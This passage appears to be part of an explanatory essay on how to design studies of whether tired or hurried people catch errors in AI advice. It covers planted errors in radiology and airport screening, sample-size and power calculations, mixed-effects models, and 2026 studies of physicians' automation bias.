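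Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the rarity of cancer, and the results match other research on the prevalence effect. But the radiologists were also in a laboratory, with no interruptions from their normal work, and knew they were taking part in a study. The experiment can't show how much each factor contributed. Separating their effects would have required a laboratory session with cancers as rare as in practice. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the real rate at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. At three per 1,000, a session with 50 cancers would need almost 17,000 mammograms.

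Whatever the cause, a laboratory test would have greatly overstated how well these radiologists found cancer at work. Experiments in which a third or half of the AI's advice is wrong may likewise overstate how well people catch its errors.

### Three ways to plant AI errors safely

The first method, which Evans and colleagues used, is to mix simulated cases into real work. It suits jobs that people do through a screen, such as reading scans, checking letters or reviewing code. A hospital could add an invented patient's record with a faulty AI summary and block any order a doctor makes for that patient. The radiologists in the Evans study read their images in batches, hours or days after the scans, so a few extra cases did little harm. In an emergency department, a doctor would soon notice that the patient wasn't there, and a real patient would have to wait while she read the record.

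In the second method, staff review past cases during their shifts. Researchers can choose closed cases with known outcomes, including some where the AI was wrong, and ask a doctor to judge five of them during a break from patients. Her tiredness is real, and her answers don't affect any patient's care. The software could also randomize the hour of the review, so that the same doctor judges some cases in the second hour of her shift and others in the ninth.

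This method is weaker because the doctor knows it is an exercise. The nearest evidence comes from Evans and colleagues, whose radiologists missed far fewer cancers in a laboratory session than in normal work, although the session did not take place during shifts. If doctors also skip the review whenever the department is busy, the researchers lose data from the hours when errors are most likely to go unnoticed. They should record every skipped review and the reason for it.

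The third method is to show wrong advice about a real case and reveal the error as soon as the person has responded. Airports can do this because the software reveals the error before the bag moves on. A pharmacy could do the same if its system held each prescription until the correction appeared. The method would be too risky in a resuscitation room, where a doctor may give a spoken order before any software can intervene. In a pharmacy, a planted error could still mislead someone about a real patient if the correction failed, so invented records are safer where practical.

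Telling people about a planted error straight away also teaches them that the aid can fail, so the study no longer measures how they respond to a first failure. Evans and colleagues limited this effect by revealing a planted case only when a radiologist was about to report an abnormality. Radiologists who missed the cancer received no message, so they learned nothing about the test from missing it.

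Researchers who want to measure first failures could similarly hold back the message for invented patients and explain everything at the end. They can't wait with a real patient or bag, because someone has to correct the mistake immediately.

### Knowing that some errors are tests

Staff will usually know that some errors are planted, even if they don't know which. The radiologists had consented to the study but apparently couldn't tell which cases were tests, since none reported recognising one. Airport screeners know that projected threats measure their performance, and some can recognise them, which lets them score well without doing better at the job. They also have a reason to do so, because in the European Union screeners whose scores are too low must take extra training, and some airports reward or penalise people according to their scores.

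Knowing about a test may also change how attentive people are in general. In a four-month airport experiment, screeners who worked longer sessions reported feeling more engaged than those who kept to the usual schedule. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the screeners knew they were contributing to research, could decide when to stop, and could sit away from the busy checkpoint.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which gives people good reason to look harder for them. If an AI makes a mistake in 0.5% of its outputs and an employer plants mistakes in another 2%, staff will meet five times as many errors. Their detection rate might be excellent during the study and fall once the planting stops. Airports keep projecting threats indefinitely because they want the extra vigilance. But an employer who plants errors only for a short audit will probably see better results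 than in everyday work.

Researchers could measure part of the effect of awareness of testing by telling a random half of the teams when the planted errors will begin. All staff would have consented months earlier to occasional tests, and every team would receive the same planted errors. If the informed teams caught more of them, the difference would show how much the announcement had helped.

### A fatigue experiment at a working airport

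Planted threats also let researchers run experiments on fatigue during live work. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, obtained permission to let one group work for up to 60 minutes while another kept to the usual limit. They assigned screeners to the groups at random and analysed results from 22 in the 60-minute group and 19 in the 20-minute group.

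Both groups found about 86% of projected threats. In the longer condition, detection clearly declined with time only when screeners had to inspect many bags per minute. They also became faster and sent fewer bags for manual search. This looks more like a change of strategy to save effort than a simple loss of ability, but the researchers couldn't be sure because they did not know how many of the searched bags were harmless.

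Safety limited how much fatigue the researchers could produce. The aviation authority required them to monitor detection and stop the study if security was at risk, and screeners could end a session whenever they felt tired. The screeners' sessions averaged 35 minutes instead of 60. Those still working after 50 minutes were probably the ones who felt well, so the experiment may underestimate how much performance declines in people who have to continue.

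Differences between screeners were much larger than the effects of time and workload. Studies of AI errors at work should therefore, where possible, compare each person's own performance at random points early and late in their shifts. An airport with automatic threat detection would be a good place to try this because it already plants test threats, records every response and can correct mistakes before the passenger leaves.

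## How many people and planted errors a study needs

An airport can collect thousands of responses to planted threats, but a laboratory that keeps people awake all night gets far fewer. In the Berlin night experiment, 7 of 16 rested students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, compared with 1 of 16 sleep-deprived students. If one student had decided differently, this difference might not have been statistically significant.

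### Testing 7 of 16 against 1 of 16

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if sleep loss made no difference. In that case, the eight students who followed the wrong diagnosis would have done so day or night, and only chance would have determined how many were in each group.

1. There are 10,518,300 ways to pick which 8 of the 32 students make the error.
2. To get the observed result, 7 of them must come from the 16 daytime students (11,440 ways) and 1 from the 16 night students (16 ways). That makes 11,440 × 16 = 183,040 ways, or 1.74% of the total.
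3. The only more extreme result in this direction has all eight in the daytime group. There are 12,870 ways to get it, or 0.12%, which brings the sum to 1.86%.
4. An equally uneven split in the other direction would also have counted as a difference, so the figure doubles to 3.7%.

The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.04, just under the usual limit of 0.05. It would have been 0.08 if six daytime students had followed the diagnosis instead of seven, or 0.11 if two night students had followed it instead of one. The Berlin researchers reported a p-value below 0.02, but they used an analysis of variance, which suits continuous measurements better than a few yes-or-no results.

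The observed difference is 37.5 percentage points. Newcombe's method, which suits small groups, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 61 points. The true effect could therefore range from modestly reducing these errors to nearly eliminating them.

### Planning for a smaller effect

Someone who repeats the experiment shouldn't count on a difference of 38 points. A more cautious plan would aim to detect a fall from 44% to 25%. The approximate number of people needed in each group is:

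n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the study would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With these rates, n = 7.84 × (0.246 + 0.188) ÷ 0.036, or about 95. A slightly more exact formula gives 98, and Fisher's test requires about 108. If a laboratory can supervise four people a night, the sleep-deprived group alone would take about 25 nights.

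The required number rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. Detecting a fall from 44% to 35% takes about 460 people per group.

With only 16 people per group, a study would detect the fall from 44% to 25% about 11% of the time. In groups of this size, a difference must be at least five people (none against five), or 31 percentage points, to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 19 points, every significant result in the right direction will exaggerate it. The Berlin estimate may well be too high for this reason, even if sleep loss did make the students more careful.

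### One first failure or many errors

A study of first failures gets only one yes-or-no answer per person. Planting more errors provides more data, but less than one might expect, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is r, then m answers from one person carry about as much information about the group as this many answers from different people:

m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

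With a correlation of 0.3, five planted errors per person are worth 2.3 independent answers, ten are worth 2.7 and a hundred are worth 3.3. Ten errors each would thus cut the 98 people per group to about 37, but going from ten to a hundred would save few people. (This applies when the tired and rested groups contain different people. If everyone works in both states, their lasting differences cancel out and extra errors stay useful for longer.)

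The extra errors also change how people behave, as a single early failure did in Berlin. If sleep loss makes people slower to learn from failures, a tired group might catch the first error as often as a rested group but catch the tenth less often. An average over all ten errors would hide that change.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with such changes. They divide the effect of an algorithm on, say, a doctor's 60th case into two parts. The immediate effect is the difference between a doctor who first gets the algorithm at case 60 and one who has never had it. The habituation effect is the difference between a doctor who has had it since case 1 and one who first gets it at case 60. The two effects can have opposite signs, for instance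 if a tool helps at first and then makes people careless.

A common design randomly shows or hides the advice on each case. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the results when people's behaviour changes with exposure to the algorithm, because it has already influenced the people who judge the cases without advice. They propose giving people the algorithm at different, randomly chosen times and removing it at different times, while some people have it throughout and others never have it.

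Fatigue researchers could borrow this idea for planted errors. Everyone would get the same critical error at the same late position, but the earlier errors would start at different points for different people, and some people would see no errors before the critical one. The researchers could then estimate how much suspicion each earlier error creates, and whether tired people become suspicious more slowly. A simpler compromise is to analyse everyone's first error separately and use the later ones for a different question, such as how well people detect errors once they know the aid can fail.

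### A model for repeated answers

When each person answers several times, a simple count treats 37 people with ten answers each as 370 people, which makes the result look far more certain than it is. A mixed-effects logistic model avoids this. For person i and planted error j, it can take this form:

ln[pᵢⱼ ÷ (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = β₀ + β₁Tired + β₂Hurried + β₃(Tired × Hurried) + β₄Position + uᵢ + wⱼ

- pᵢⱼ is the probability that this person accepts this piece of wrong advice. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1.
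- β₀ is the starting level, for an average rested person with no time limit and an average error. A value of −0.24 corresponds to 44%.
- Tired is 1 after a night without sleep and 0 otherwise, and β₁ is the effect of tiredness when there is no time limit. A value of −0.86 would lower the 44% to 25%.
- Hurried is 1 under a time limit and 0 otherwise, so β₂ is the effect of the limit on rested people.
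- β₃ is the extra effect of the time limit on tired people, beyond its effect on rested people.
- Position is the number of planted errors the person has already met, and β₄ is the change with each one. It will be negative if people grow suspicious.
- uᵢ is the person's own tendency to accept advice. The model assumes that these tendencies follow a normal curve around zero and estimates their spread. If the standard deviation is 1, a rather trusting person (one standard deviation above average) accepts 68% of the errors that an average person accepts 44% of the time, and a rather sceptical one accepts 22%.
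- wⱼ is the same kind of term for the error itself, since some errors fool nearly everyone.

If each person works both rested and tired, the model should also let the effect of tiredness vary from person to person. Otherwise a few people who cope badly with sleep loss could make the average effect look more certain than it is. If suspicion builds up more slowly in tired people, the model should also include a Tired × Position term.

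Several answers per person can make a small sample informative. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians judged six cases each. Average accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the 95% interval for the adjusted difference was 8.3 to 19.7 points. This interval is much narrower than the one from the Berlin study, which had only 12 fewer participants.

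### Whether time pressure matters more after sleep loss

It takes a crossed design, in which people work in every combination of the two states, to find out whether hurry does more harm to tired people than to rested ones. Suppose the true rates of misuse are these:

| | No time limit | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rested | 20% | 30% |
| Tired | 20% | 40% |

The time limit adds 10 points for rested people and 20 for tired people, so the interaction, the difference between these effects, is 10 points. If each person gives one answer, detecting the interaction takes about 600 people in each of the four groups, or 2,400 in all. Detecting the 10-point effect of the limit on rested people would take about 580 in all. The interaction needs roughly four times as many people because its estimate combines the chance errors of four rates instead of two, and the participants are spread over twice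 as many groups.

No sleep laboratory is likely to test 2,400 people. A realistic study would show each person several planted errors, both with and without the time limit, in a random order, although people will become suspicious. The effect of a time limit can also continue after the limit is removed, as it did in the logic-puzzle experiment.

Researchers sometimes try to avoid the problem by testing each group separately. Suppose time pressure raises misuse by 20 points in tired people and 12 points in rested people, each give or take 15. The difference between the two effects is 8 points, give or take 21, and could easily be zero. These results therefore don't establish that time pressure harms only tired people, even though the effect is significant only in that group.

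Whether an interaction exists can also depend on the scale. Suppose a time limit raises misuse from 10% to 20% in rested people and from 30% to 49% in tired people. The increase in percentage points is almost twice as large for the tired, but the limit multiplies the odds by about 2.25 in both groups, so β₃ is close to zero. Percentage points are more useful to an employer who wants to know how many extra errors will get through. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data.

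### Why a non-significant result does not show safety

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports on physicians who sometimes saw an AI's suggested diagnosis during the consultation. Their first diagnosis matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when the AI ran in the background and they couldn't.

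In a mixed-effects model, the odds of a match were 2.08 times as high when the suggestion was visible (95% interval 0.89 to 5.19, p = 0.09). The result isn't significant, but the data fit a fivefold increase in the odds about as well as a slight decrease, so they are not evidence that showing wrong suggestions is harmless.

The same applies to fatigue, and sleep studies are often smaller than this. Researchers who want to show that tiredness does little harm have to say in advance how much harm would matter, for example a 10-percentage-point rise in misuse, and show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. If the true misuse rate is 25% in both groups, this takes about 290 people per group for 80% power. With fewer people, it is better to report the interval and leave the question open.

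### How the starting rate limits what a study can detect

If rested people already accept nearly all the wrong advice, tired people can hardly do worse. This is a ceiling effect. The table shows what would happen if tiredness doubled the odds of accepting wrong advice:

| Misuse when rested | Misuse when tired | People needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 33% | About 170 |
| 50% | 67% | About 130 |
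| 90% | 95% | About 490 |

Two 2026 studies of physicians show how high the baseline rate of missed AI errors can be when nobody has tried to tire the participants. One is a preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, reported second-hand in Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* The researchers gave 225 physicians written neurocritical care cases with AI advice. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the targeted decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound.

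The 49.4% rate of harmful decisions leaves plenty of room for tiredness to raise it, and according to the table it is a good baseline. Only 2 of the 225 physicians detected that someone had manipulated the advice, so an experiment that counted detections could not show tired physicians doing noticeably worse. About half of the targeted decisions were still not harmful, which suggests that physicians often rejected the bad option on medical grounds without suspecting the AI. Asking people whether they noticed something wrong is therefore a poor substitute for recording their decisions.

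The other study, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), tested 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug.

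| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treated, labelled highly sensitive | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Treated, labelled barely sensitive | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, highly sensitive (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, barely sensitive (0 to 100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians kept following the labels despite the evidence, but in the first experiment their own decisions made that evidence misleading. Because they withheld the drug from many patients with the "barely sensitive" label, about 48% of these patients would have recovered, compared with 65% of the others. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to limit her comparison to the patients she had treated.

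The 89.3% does not measure how often physicians accepted errors, because the drug worked and treating everyone was the best policy. It is also close to its ceiling, since tiredness could raise it by at most 11 points. The 34-point gap between the two labels is a better measure of reliance and has more room to grow. Judging by how much this gap varied among the physicians, a study would need about 210 rested and 210 tired physicians to detect whether tiredness widened it by another 10 points. Vinas and colleagues needed far fewer to detect the gap itself because every physician saw both labels.

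Physicians don't always follow poor advice this readily. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 critical care physicians on difficult cases where an AI often performed badly. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for those without advice. Always following the AI would have meant choosing the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions.

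The opposite problem arises when people do very well from the start. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, radiologists were so accurate on most cases that advice could hardly improve their results. The Berlin students were close to a similar limit, because they already opened 92% of the necessary readings in the daytime and could add at most 8 percentage points at night. The X-ray researchers also planned for 128 physicians in each of two groups but could recruit only 117 and 106, so they may have missed small effects.

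Since starting rates differ this much between tasks, researchers should measure them in a pilot with rested people before fixing the sample size. If the pilot group accepts 90% of the planted errors, researchers should make the contradictory evidence easier to find or understand. If it accepts almost none, they should make the errors subtler, particularly when they want to know whether tiredness makes people more careful. A pilot of 20 people gives only a rough estimate. If 8 of them accept an error, the true rate could be from about 22% to 61%, so the sample size should be large enough for the less favourable rates in that range.
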